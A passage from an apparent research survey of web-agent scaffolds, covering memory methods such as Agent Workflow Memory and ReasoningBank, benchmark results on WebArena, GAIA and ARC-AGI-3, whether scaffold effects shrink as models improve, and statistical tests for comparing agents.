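GPT-5.1 at high effort gained 3 points, or ten tasks, from every kind of history, although its average input ranged from about 14,000 to 39,000 tokens across them. Chance could explain a gain that small for a single model, but history beat no history in 26 of 27 comparisons, so the benefit is very likely real. On average, keeping only the changes worked almost as well as keeping nine full pages and used about a third of the input.

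History helped most when the model did little thinking. In the four models that ran at two thinking settings, including the last four pages added an average of 5.7 points at the lower setting and 2.1 at the higher one. History can show an agent that its last click had no effect, which gives it a reason to try something else. Enomoto and colleagues also found that agents with history repeated their previous action less often, especially at the lower settings, and that success was higher among agents that repeated themselves less.

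Adding earlier trees made the input longer but, unlike HTML, did not hurt the weaker models. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b lost 18.8 points when it switched from the tree to HTML but gained 2.4 with nine earlier trees, so length alone probably doesn't explain the loss with HTML. GPT-5.1 gained far more from HTML (17.5 points) than from nine earlier trees (3 points), so on these tasks a developer should use extra tokens for the current page first. Enomoto and colleagues did not test HTML and history together.

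The model accounts for 95% of the variance in this table, the history for 3%, and the interaction between them for 2%. However, WorkArena is only a mild test of memory.

### Longer tasks

*WebChoreArena* has 532 tasks. Some require the agent to collect a large amount of information from a page, and others require it to recall something many pages later or calculate with numbers it has seen. Sixty-five of the tasks span several websites. An agent that sees only the current page should do badly on many of these tasks, whichever model it uses.

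On the hospital tasks in *MedicalHarness*, one agent lost 39 points when its history overflowed the input limit. *HyMem* (2026) reports that removing its memory management lowered scores by 9.0 points on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions, and by 18.6 points on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. Its scaffold discards old history as the task proceeds and relies on the memory to preserve the state of the task. The ablation therefore shows that such a scaffold needs something to replace the discarded history, but it doesn't show whether this memory works better than keeping the full history.

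A fairer test changes only how the agent's history is handled. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026) does this for search and data analysis. It compares full history, a sliding window, summaries and other methods, while keeping the model, scaffold, tools, prompt and stopping rule the same. Running the same comparison on WebChoreArena would show which kind of memory suits long web tasks.

Du makes the much broader claim that having or lacking memory often makes a larger difference than the choice of model. On MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, replacing an agent's active memory with a long input lowered task completion from over 80% to about 45%. Du's other examples come from a simulated town and the game Minecraft. Agents can hardly succeed at any of these tasks without earlier information. The model mattered far more on WorkArena, where agents can usually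 succeed without it.

### Agent Workflow Memory

Memory can also carry over from one task to the next. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, had GPT-4 extract reusable procedures, which they call workflows, from its own successful runs:

1. The agent attempts a task, and a model judges whether it succeeded.
2. If the judge counts the run as a success, GPT-4 extracts short routines from it and replaces specific values with placeholders. "Dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}".
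3. The scaffold adds these workflows to the model's input for later tasks on the same website.

Each step of a workflow describes the page and records the agent's reasoning and action. An agent that completes a kettle refund might save a workflow for finding an order number and later reuse it to track a parcel. On WebArena's map, the agent first saved a workflow for finding a place by name and then built on it to look up a place's zip code.

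With workflows, GPT-4 completed 35.5% of WebArena's tasks while reading only the accessibility tree. A BrowserGym agent with the same input completed 15.0%, and one that also read HTML completed 23.5%. The workflows also reduced the average number of steps from 7.9 to 5.9. The agent didn't need much experience to benefit from the memory, since most of the improvement on the map tasks came within the first 40.

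Wang, Mao and colleagues also tried a version without abstraction, which kept whole successful runs after removing duplicates and invalid actions. It scored 35.6%. So on WebArena, past successes helped a great deal, but extracting procedures from them did not raise the score further.

### The Hierarchical Memory Tree

Saved runs can mislead an agent on another website, where the buttons have different numbers and the steps come in a different order. In *Enhancing Web Agents with a Hierarchical Memory Tree* (March 2026), Tan, Gao and Wu tried to solve this by storing each run at three levels. In the kettle example, the top level would contain the goal, getting a refund. The middle level would contain stages such as finding the order and filling in the form, each with conditions that should hold before and after it. The lowest level records actions and identifies each element by its role and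 label, such as a button marked "Submit", instead of by its number on the original page.

At every step, the scaffold first retrieves stages that might fit, using this score:

Score = 0.7 × similarity to the task and recent steps + 0.3 × overlap between the stage's conditions and the page

Suppose the stage "confirm the refund" has a similarity of 0.7 but an overlap of only 0.1 with the open page, while "fill in the form" has a similarity of 0.6 and an overlap of 0.5. Their combined scores are 0.52 and 0.57, so "fill in the form" ranks higher even though its description is less similar. A model acting as planner then chooses a stage, and another call chooses the element. If the planner isn't confident, the scaffold widens the search, and if that fails, the agent acts without memory.

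With GPT-4 and no training, the system completed 38.7% of WebArena's tasks. The table shows the results after Tan and colleagues removed parts of the system. The last column gives the percentage of correct steps on Mind2Web, for websites absent from the memory. Mind2Web is a collection of recorded tasks in which the agent predicts one step at a time.

| Version | WebArena tasks (%) | Mind2Web steps on new sites (%) |
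|---|---|---|
| Full system | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| No confidence check | 37.8 | 38.9 |
| No conditions before and after stages | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| Original element identifiers | 34.5 | 12.4 |
| No planner | 33.5 | 35.8 |
| Flat list of past steps | 32.1 | 33.2 |

Replacing descriptions with the original identifiers lowered scores by 4 points on WebArena, where the sites stay the same, and by 27 points on new sites. The exact size of the second drop is doubtful, because the paper also says the agent located 12.4% of elements with those identifiers, and getting a step right takes more than locating the element. But a drop on new sites makes sense, since a number copied from one website is useless on another.

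The tree accounts for only part of the full system's 6.6-point lead over the flat list on WebArena. Removing the planner lowered the score by 5.2 points, and the planner is an extra model call that may help simply by making the model think about where it is in the task. Tan and colleagues did not test their scaffold without memory, so the total contribution of memory is unknown.

Stored conditions can also cause errors. In one run, a confirmation button opened a pop-up, but the stored condition required the page's address to change. The planner treated the click as failed, and the agent kept clicking. On a shopping site, the same mistake could submit several refund requests.

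### SCAFFOLD and the effect of training

Agent Workflow Memory and the Hierarchical Memory Tree leave the model unchanged, so any gain comes from what they supply in its input. *SCAFFOLD*, by He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a system that also trains the model on its successes. (SCAFFOLD is only the system's name and has nothing to do with scaffolds in general.)

In each of five rounds, the agent attempts a pool of tasks and keeps the successful runs. The system groups runs from the same site with similar instructions. When a group has at least two runs, GPT-4o writes a short program, called a skill, that covers them, with parameters for whatever differs. A skill enters the library only if it also works on a run from the group that GPT-4o did not use. New skills can call older ones, and every second round the system merges duplicates and deletes unused skills. It then trains the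 agent's model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the successful runs.

These skills are both memories and combined actions, because the model can execute each one with a single call. The full system scored 42.7% on WebArena. He, Zhang and colleagues ran Agent Workflow Memory with the same small model and got 24.3%, while AgentOccam, which has no cross-task memory, got 16.8%.

Their ablations make it possible to separate retrieval from training:

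| Version | WebArena (%) |
|---|---|
| Training on the agent's own successes, no library | 30.4 |
| Library, no training | 34.7 |
| Library, ordinary training on the same successful runs | 38.6 |
| Library, training that also includes the plan of skills | 41.6 |
| Full system, which also learns to predict the next skill | 42.7 |

Training added 8.0 points to an agent that already had the library, and about half of that came from teaching the model when to use its skills. The library added 12.3 points to an agent that already had training, but part of this gain came from the library helping the agent complete more tasks, which gave it more to learn from. The table doesn't include an agent with neither. If we use AgentOccam's 16.8% as the baseline, the library alone adds 17.9 points and training alone adds 13.6. Together they add 25.9 points, less than the 31.5 we get by summing their separate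 gains, so their benefits partly overlap.

*Mem-π* (2026) trains a separate model to write the memory and leaves the agent's model unchanged, so developers can use it with an agent model they can't train themselves.

### Repeated templates

WebArena is a favourable benchmark for all these methods because its 812 tasks come from only 241 templates. Apart from the first task in each template, the other 571 tasks (70%) repeat the wording of an earlier task with different names or products. An agent that has saved a successful run can often repeat it with one value changed. *PlugMem* (2026) divides WebArena's tasks by template to test whether memory helps with related tasks.

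Wang, Mao and colleagues checked how much their result depended on repetition by running their agent on 197 tasks, each from a different template. It scored 33.2%, compared with 20.5% for the agent with only the accessibility tree. The lead fell from 20.5 points on the full benchmark to 12.7 points, so repetition seems to account for a good part of the gain but not all of it. These tasks still share websites, so a workflow for opening an order list can help with many different requests.

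Tan and colleagues report no such test for WebArena. SCAFFOLD depends on similar tasks even more directly, because it creates a skill only after two similar successes on the same site, and WebArena's templates produce many similar tasks. He, Zhang and colleagues also don't mention separate training and test tasks for WebArena. If the tasks weren't separate, the 42.7% includes tasks the agent had already practised for several rounds, with WebArena's own checkers selecting the successes. Replacing the checkers with a model as judge lowered the score only to 40.2%, but that doesn't rule out practice on the test tasks.

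### New websites

Tests on new websites avoid most of this repetition. On Mind2Web, Wang, Mao and colleagues compared GPT-4 using saved workflows to MindAct, an earlier agent without them. On websites outside the training data but in familiar fields such as travel, workflows raised the share of correct steps from 30.1% to 33.7%, and the share of tasks with every step correct from 2.0% to 2.3%. In entirely new fields, the share of correct steps rose from 18.6% to 32.6%. However, Tan and colleagues list MindAct's score on that test as 26.4%, which would reduce the gain from 14 percentage points to 6.2.

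An online version, which saved workflows during the test, did slightly better, with 33.9% of steps correct on new websites and 35.5% in new fields. But after a few tasks on a website, that site is no longer new to the agent. The Hierarchical Memory Tree got 39.7% of steps right on new websites using only memories from other sites, but completed just 3.2% of whole tasks.

SCAFFOLD has the strongest results on new sites. He, Zhang and colleagues trained it on nine of Online-Mind2Web's twelve website categories and tested it on the other three (jobs, travel and government services). The full system completed 43.5% of those tasks, and the version with the library but no training 34.0%. The best competing system completed 26.3%, and AgentOccam 18.1%. Retrieved skills therefore helped on unfamiliar sites even without training. Many of the skills are general, such as logging in or filtering results,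 and locate page elements by description. Transfer was weaker between sites with less in common. After practising only on GitHub, whose pages work very differently from a shop's, the agent completed 27% to 31% of the tasks on other websites.

### A re-test with a stronger agent

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) re-tested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, a newer method that saves general lessons from both successes and failures. They used GPT-5-mini in the scaffold from WALT and ran each test three times. The agent completed 54.8% of WebArena's tasks without cross-task memory, 54.1% with Agent Workflow Memory and 56.3% with ReasoningBank. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance, and the ReasoningBank result was still inconclusive after three more runs.

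These runs used WebArena's default order, which starts with easier tasks. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the scores fell to between 49.1% and 50.7%, clearly below the score of the agent without memory. Templates still repeat after shuffling, and 571 tasks still come after a similar one. Repetition therefore doesn't guarantee a gain, and an agent that starts with hard tasks may save bad advice before it has learned anything useful.

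Some of the advice the agent saved was impossible to follow, such as using APIs, which its scaffold did not allow, or asking the user for confirmation when no user was there. On one map task, the directions page failed to load, so the agent estimated the driving time from the straight-line distance between two coordinates. The answer happened to be right, so the agent saved the method and used it again on later tasks. When the model that writes the memories was given more information, including the marking criteria and any failed clicks, ReasoningBank's score in one shuffled order rose from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the score with no memory.

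Ye and colleagues suggest that these methods worked better for weaker agents, but their other results don't clearly support this. The weaker gpt-oss-120b scored 40.6% without memory and 40.5% with ReasoningBank. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.0 points in the default order, whereas the original ReasoningBank study reported a gain of 7.2 points for the same model on 684 tasks. Gemini's scores without memory were similar in the two studies (49.0% and 46.7%), so a stronger starting point can't explain much of the difference. The original result came from a single run, and Ye and colleagues found gaps of up to 10 points between runs on some sites.

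Weaker models may also be less able to ignore irrelevant advice. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) finds that a weak model needs less memory than a strong one. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) finds that when agents had no strong preference about what to do on WebArena tasks, they adopted conflicting advice 25 to 41 points more often than helpful advice. This is partly because helpful advice often recommends what the agent would have done anyway, so it has little room to help, while bad advice can still do harm.

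### A fair control

A memory system adds text to the model's input and often adds model calls. To test whether its way of organising memory helps, researchers should compare it with raw examples of the same length. One agent would get no memory, a second would get 3,000 tokens of earlier runs, and a third would get 3,000 tokens of procedures extracted from those runs. All three would use the same model, scaffold and number of model calls per step. All the test tasks should come from templates that weren't used to build the memory, and some should come from websites that weren't used either. Each agent should run several times, with the tasks in different orders.

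None of the results above meets all these conditions, but several nearly meet one or two. In Wang, Mao and colleagues' experiment, nearly raw records of past runs worked as well as extracted workflows. On SCUBA, a benchmark of 267 tasks in customer-management software, Ye and colleagues' agent completed 29.7% of the tasks without memory, 33.2% with raw examples, 31.1% with ReasoningBank and 28.0% with workflows. These differences are small for a benchmark of that size, but they give no reason to prefer the extracted versions.

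*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found the opposite on 83 tasks. Skills produced more successes than raw runs and used fewer tokens, while workflows used the fewest. The Hierarchical Memory Tree also beat its flat list with less text, about 3,100 input tokens per step compared with 11,450. The tree's lead therefore can't be due to extra text, though its shorter input might explain it, because the flat list could have done better if the scaffold had cut it to the same length.

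## Does the scaffold matter less as models improve?

If stronger models need less help, a model's scores in different scaffolds should converge as models improve. But stronger models may instead make better use of rich tools and information, in which case the gaps would persist or even grow. In an engineering post about coding agents, Anthropic expects some of both. It says that some problems will disappear with the next model, but that better models also make room for scaffolds that take on harder tasks.

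The experiments on page formats and actions give mixed evidence. Combined actions helped weaker models but did not help GPT-5, while full HTML helped several strong models and hurt many weaker ones. Neither experiment was designed to test whether scores converge.

### Five models on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, set out to test this. Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. One hypothesis was that three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) would vary less across scaffolds than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The tasks came from GAIA, whose questions require web research, file reading and reasoning over several steps.

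Each model ran in three scaffolds:

- ReAct is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- In planner-actor-rater, the same model plays three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater either accepts the answer or sends it back.
- In planner-executor, the model first writes a complete plan without tools. A fresh call then receives the plan and carries it out.

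Each model-scaffold pair had three attempts at each of 53 easier questions (level 1) and 86 harder ones (level 2). GAIA's own scoring program graded the answers.

Of the 6,255 planned runs, 314 broke off because the evaluation software did not recognise an error code from Anthropic's web-fetching tool. All 314 used Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Starace calculated the results twice, once counting these runs as failures and once excluding them. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

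| Model | Level 1, faulty runs as failures | Level 1, without faulty runs | Level 2, faulty runs as failures | Level 2, without faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 14.0 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The effect of the scaffold differed between models (p < 0.0001 in every version of the analysis), but not in the way Starace had predicted. Without the faulty runs, Opus, the strongest Claude model, had the largest gap between scaffolds at level 2, scoring 55.8% in ReAct and 83.7% in planner-actor-rater.

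Opus is the main exception, however. At level 1 without the faulty runs, the prediction held for all five models. At level 2, the three frontier models had an average gap of 16.8 points, compared with 24.1 for Sonnet and Haiku. GPT-5.5's gap may be due to chance. The difference between the best and worst of three scores can't be negative, so chance alone produces a gap, and none of GPT-5.5's differences between any two scaffolds was large enough to rule out chance.

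The 28-point gap for Opus is probably also too large. According to Starace, the fault occurred after the software had removed older material from the model's input, which happens in long runs. Long runs tend to involve hard questions, so leaving out the faulty runs probably makes the planning scaffolds look better than they were. Counting all the faulty runs as failures makes the scaffolds look worse than they were and reduces the gap to 14 points. If half of Opus's 43 faulty planner-actor-rater runs at level 2 would have succeeded without the fault, the gap would be about 22 points.

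### Different tools in one scaffold

The tools also differed between scaffolds. ReAct gave the model a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds gave it a search tool and a text editor. The search tool also varied between models, because it used the model provider's own search service where there was one. The table gives the level 2 scores in per cent, excluding the faulty runs.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
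|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of their structure. Haiku's score differed by 26 points between the two, Sonnet's by 3.5 and Opus's by 1.3. At level 1, Haiku's differed by 25 points and no other model's by more than 3. Without ReAct, the Claude results look much more like convergence. Haiku may have done badly in planner-executor because that scaffold never revises a poor plan. Gemini fits the pattern less well, since it is a frontier model and its level 2 scores still differed by 11 points.

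Opus's large gap is therefore weak evidence about whether planning and rating help strong models. The gap may have arisen because Opus, with its reasoning turned off, was bad at operating this particular browser, or because Anthropic's search service was much better. Either way, the gap is still a scaffold effect. ReAct's tools may also explain why ReAct used 22 tool calls per attempt at level 2, while the planning scaffolds used 9 and 6. Finding a page takes several actions in a browser, but a search takes one.

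Starace had planned to let the models reason at length before answering but turned this off to save money. A written plan may partly replace that reasoning, so the planning scaffolds might help less in normal use, with reasoning on.

### Gaps near the top of the scale

Scores can also converge because they have little room left to rise. A scaffold that prevents half of an agent's failures raises a score of 40% to 70%, but a score of 90% only to 95%. The gain shrinks from 30 points to 5, although the scaffold still prevents half of the failures. The best agent on Online-Mind2Web already scores 97%, so no scaffold can add more than 3 points to its score.

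Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, gives a real example from outside the web. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Rodionov compared a general agent, which runs unchanged in any environment, with an agent specialised for these games. Both were based on Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. The score, out of 100, is higher when an agent completes more levels and uses fewer actions. The last column shows the share of the general agent's shortfall from 100 that the specialised agent eliminated.

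| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | Specialised agent | Difference | Shortfall eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 53.2 | 25.6 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 71.1 | 20.7 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 92.2 | 21.4 | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 97.9 | 8.3 | 79% |

The specialised scaffold's advantage fell from 26 points to 8, but it more than doubled as a share of the remaining shortfall. Neither measure is correct for every purpose, but the fall in points clearly doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol no longer needed the scaffold.

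Scores can also reach a ceiling below 100%. On GAIA's level 1, the best scores of Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 were all between 83.6% and 84.9%. Some of the remaining questions may have faulty stored answers or depend on web pages that have changed. If so, these models had almost no room to improve, which would explain why their gaps were so small at this level. Starace considers it possible that this is a ceiling effect, but also that scaffolds matter more for strong models on hard tasks. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

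### Guidance the model could have given itself

Rodionov's specialised scaffold sorted the agent's observations by level and attempt, required the agent to keep a written account of how the game worked, and restarted failed attempts automatically. It supplied no extra rules or solutions for the games, and the general agent had the information and tools to carry out these procedures itself. Even GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort did better when the scaffold prescribed them.

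Two smaller changes also helped. The general agent's original prompt was to continue until it finished the task. Rodionov changed one instruction so that the agent would stop and report whenever it was unsure. Nobody read the reports, but a script replied to them by reminding the agent of its goal and telling it to carry on. This raised the ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.4 to 7.3 points across the four configurations, and raised scores in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes. On Terminal-Bench, scores changed only slightly, some up and some down.

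Rodionov then had the script, rather than the model, restart the game after each failure. The agent already had the rule about restarting, yet the change closed 34% to 60% of the remaining gap to the specialised agent.

More computing may account for some of these gains. By Rodionov's cost measure, the specialised agent used almost seven times as much computing as the general one with GPT-5.5 at high effort, and 1.7 times as much with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. The experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the procedures.

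The maze results also partly support the idea that stronger models make better use of information. Seven practice mazes before the real one lowered GPT-5.5's scores in every comparison. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores at extra-high effort, but at maximum effort they raised them with only one of the two prompt versions.

### Published scores on WebArena and coding tasks

The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* has the widest collection of scores on WebArena itself. It lists 16 models or model families, but only six individual models have two different scores in named scaffolds. The table shows their lowest and highest success rates, in per cent.

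| Model | Lowest | Highest | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 22.0 | 29.1 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4 | 20.2 | 33.0 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 33.3 | 45.7 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 54.6 | 35.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2 | 52.1 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.2 | 71.6 | 20.4 |

The ranges don't shrink from older to newer models, but this is weak evidence against convergence because the scores come from separate, uncontrolled studies. A model tested in many scaffolds will also tend to have a wider range than one tested in two. Gemini 3 Pro's highest score comes from OpAgent, which also relies on a second model. GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 both score above 70%, but each has only one score and so no range.

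The survey's own ranges are often larger because many start from a "model only" score. For GPT-3.5, starting there gives a range of 20.2 points instead of 7.1. The survey reports a range of 38.4 points for the Qwen3.5 family, but that row combines models of different sizes, so much of the range could come from the models.

Its coding figures are also inconclusive. On SWE-bench Verified, a fuller scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code, by 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.8 with Claude Opus 4.5. The gap seems to shrink as models improve, although reasoning settings differed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, however, scores varied across scaffolds by up to 15.7 points for GPT-5 and 20.8 for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

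Extra features can also make a scaffold worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares three fuller coding scaffolds with mini-SWE-agent, using four models on 58 sequences of programming requests. None of the fuller scaffolds raised any model's score. GPT-5.6 did as well in one of them as in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29.3 points lower in another.

### Older scaffolds with current models

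Running older scaffolds with newer models gives better evidence for web agents. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) does this for three methods of cross-task memory: Agent Workflow Memory, ReasoningBank and Agent Skill Induction, which saves successful routines as Python functions. It compares them with a plain agent without memory. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, over three runs of 655 WebArena tasks.

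| Model | Plain agent | Workflow memory | Skill induction | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.1 | 38.0 | 40.2 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7 | 27.0 | 29.0 | 24.6 |

The plain agent could take up to 15 steps per task and the others 10, because memory systems use additional tokens. With Gemini, the plain agent still used the fewest tokens, about 74,000 per task compared with 83,000 to 107,000. When Hajimiri and colleagues also limited the plain Gemini agent to 10 steps and gave it the same unshortened pages, it averaged 41.4%, so the memory systems brought no gain even with the same number of steps.

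Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that current models already have many of the planning and navigation skills such scaffolds were meant to provide. This is plausible, since Agent Workflow Memory had raised GPT-4's score by about 20 points in 2024. But they did not rerun GPT-4, and part of the change may come from a stronger baseline. If models gain less from scaffolds because they already have these skills, one would also expect the weakest model to benefit most. Instead, the weakest, GPT-5.4-mini, lost 8 points with ReasoningBank relative to the 15-step plain agent, while the other two models lost about 5. Hajimiri and colleagues think weaker models write poor advice and then have trouble ignoring it.

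The plain agent has a scaffold too, and its settings mattered. Raising Gemini's step limit from 10 to 15, with no other change, added 4 points. The study is evidence against three elaborate additions on short tasks, rather than against scaffolds in general.

A November 2026 benchmark shows a much larger difference for a newer model. In *WebArena-Pro*, Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 300 tasks in 20 web applications, including email, accounting and design software. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 30.3% of the tasks in GenericAgent, BrowserGym's minimal scaffold, and 48.0% in OpenCode, a coding scaffold that they connected to a browser. On tasks that involved more than one application, it scored 18.8% in GenericAgent and 37.5% in OpenCode.

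The two agents also had different tools for audio and video, but these can't explain the whole gap. On tasks with only text and images, OpenCode's advantage was 21 points, slightly larger than on the full benchmark. Kerboua and colleagues warn against crediting such differences to the scaffold's design alone, since the agents also differed in how many tokens they used and how often they looked at the page. Only Gemini ran in both scaffolds, so the benchmark can't show whether weaker models would have gained more or less.

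In GenericAgent, Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 25.3% of the tasks, while the open model Gemma 4 31B completed 30.3%. The difference could be chance, but one would normally expect Opus to be well ahead. Opus 4.7 did better in a more modern scaffold on another benchmark. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tested agents on research and document tasks and found that the best was Perplexity's browser Comet, running Opus 4.7. The study also tested Opus in BrowserGym's software, and reported that commercial scaffolds handled complicated pages and pop-up advertisements better.

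### Scaffolds that go out of date

An old scaffold can distort these comparisons in either direction. When the elaborate scaffold is the old one, as in Hajimiri and colleagues' study, a newer model may gain nothing from it but still gain from a scaffold designed for current models. An old baseline may hold the newer model back and make the gap between the scaffolds look larger. GenericAgent, for instance, limited the model's input to 40,000 tokens per step on WebArena-Pro, following earlier BrowserGym studies, so even a model that can use much longer pages was held to that limit.

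Anthropic's post describes how one of its engineers simplified a scaffold for building applications as newer Claude models came out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it believed it was near its input limit, so the scaffold periodically cleared the history and started a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so the engineer removed the restarts. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped making the model work on one feature at a time, and it still worked on an application for over two hours.

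Other parts were still useful. Without a separate planning step, Opus 4.6 built applications with fewer features. A second agent that tested the finished application was unnecessary for work the model could do reliably alone, but it still found missing functions in harder projects. As models improve, the same component can become useless for one task but still be worthwhile for a more ambitious one. This evidence is one engineer's judgment of a few projects, with no success rates reported, but it explains how both predictions can be partly right.

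Developers of other software agents report similar problems. One developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that changing the model could make a whole system better or worse even when the scaffold stayed the same. The study finds that rules and fallback procedures written for an older model can restrict a stronger one and be hard to remove. Removing too much at once is also risky. The Anthropic engineer first cut the scaffold back drastically and could not match the original performance, then removed one component at a time to see which ones mattered.

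*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) suggests that stronger models may no longer need detailed step-by-step instructions, but argues that any task longer than the model's input limit will still need some scaffold. The developer interviewed about software agents expects history management and fast checking of results to still be needed after the next model is released.

*The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026) compares how three scaffolds have changed. One, DeepAgents, has been losing components as models improve, which convergence would predict. But PI, an otherwise minimal scaffold, has been gaining session records and ways to recover from failures, because agents now work alone for much longer.

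## How to separate scaffold effects from model effects

Researchers can separate scaffold effects from model effects by running many models in one scaffold, one model in many scaffolds, or every model in every scaffold. These designs measure different things, and some of the disagreement about scaffolds comes from confusing their results.

### What each design can show

The least expensive way to rank models is to run them all in the same scaffold, as Anthropic did with four Claude models on WebArena. The differences in score then come from the models, but the ranking may not hold in other scaffolds. It depends partly on how well the models read images if the scaffold supplies only screenshots, and partly on how well they handle long inputs if it supplies 50,000 tokens of HTML.

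In a 2026 blog post, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues measured how well model rankings on HAL's benchmarks carry over between scaffolds. They used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. On GAIA, τ was 0.17, which means only about 58% of pairs kept their order. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, rankings stayed largely the same across scaffolds. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research results, the ranking tended to reverse between one scaffold and Claude Code.

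Running one model in several scaffolds is useful for a developer who has already chosen the model. AgentOccam, for example, tested a series of scaffold changes with GPT-4 Turbo. The results may not apply to other models, since full HTML helped GPT-5.1 but hurt gpt-oss-20b.

To find out whether a scaffold's effect depends on the model, researchers have to run every model in every scaffold, and two models in two scaffolds are enough for a first look. Such comparisons are rare because they are expensive. Kapoor and colleagues report that evaluating one agent on Online-Mind2Web cost over $450 on average, and they left out Claude Opus 4.1 because they expected it to cost about $20,000. They also found that earlier work had run four or more of their models in the same scaffold on only two of their nine benchmarks.

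A developer may instead want to know how well each model can do in its best scaffold. On the leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* page, GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 6 points in SeeAct and trails it by 8 in Browser-Use. When each model uses its better scaffold, GPT-5 leads by 2. All three comparisons are legitimate. Gundlach and colleagues recommend keeping the scaffold the same to predict performance in a particular product, and taking a model's best score across several scaffolds to estimate the most it can do.

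Taking the best of several scores also rewards luck. If a model is equally good in five scaffolds and each score has a standard error of 2.8 points, the highest score will be about 3.3 points too high on average. This gives the model an unfair lead over one that ran in a single scaffold. Researchers can avoid this by choosing each model's scaffold on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another.

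### How large a difference has to be

If an agent succeeds with probability p, its score on n independent tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 40% success on 300 tasks, that is √(0.4 × 0.6/300) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 4.0 points. Differences due to chance alone fall within 1.96 standard errors 95% of the time, so two independent runs must differ by about 8 points before the difference can be distinguished from chance at that level.

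| Number of tasks | Standard error of one score (points) | Difference needed between two independent runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 13.6 |
| 300 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 812 | 1.7 | 4.8 |

An experiment can still miss a real 8-point difference, because chance will push the better agent's measured lead below 8 points about half the time. With 300 tasks, the true lead must be about 11 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) adds that small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because a modest effect clears the threshold only when luck makes it look larger.

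### Comparing agents task by task

The 8-point figure treats the two runs as though they used unrelated tasks. When both agents attempt the same tasks, they tend to succeed on the easy ones and fail on the hard ones, and comparing them task by task removes much of that shared variation. Jarmak gives the variance of the average difference between agents A and B as

Var(difference) = (s_A² + s_B² − 2 Cov(A, B))/n

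where s_A² and s_B² are the variances of each agent's results across tasks. The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the agents succeed on the same tasks. For results that are simply success or failure, the whole expression is close to the share of tasks on which the agents disagree, divided by n.

Suppose agent A completes 120 of 300 tasks and agent B completes 138, a lead of 6 points. If we treat the two runs as independent, the scores are too close to tell which agent is better. Now suppose the agents disagree on only 40 tasks, of which B alone completes 29 and A alone completes 11. McNemar's test uses only those 40 tasks. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so B is very likely better. If they instead disagreed on 120 tasks and B won them 69 to 51, the lead would still be 6 points, but equally good agents would produce a split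 at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

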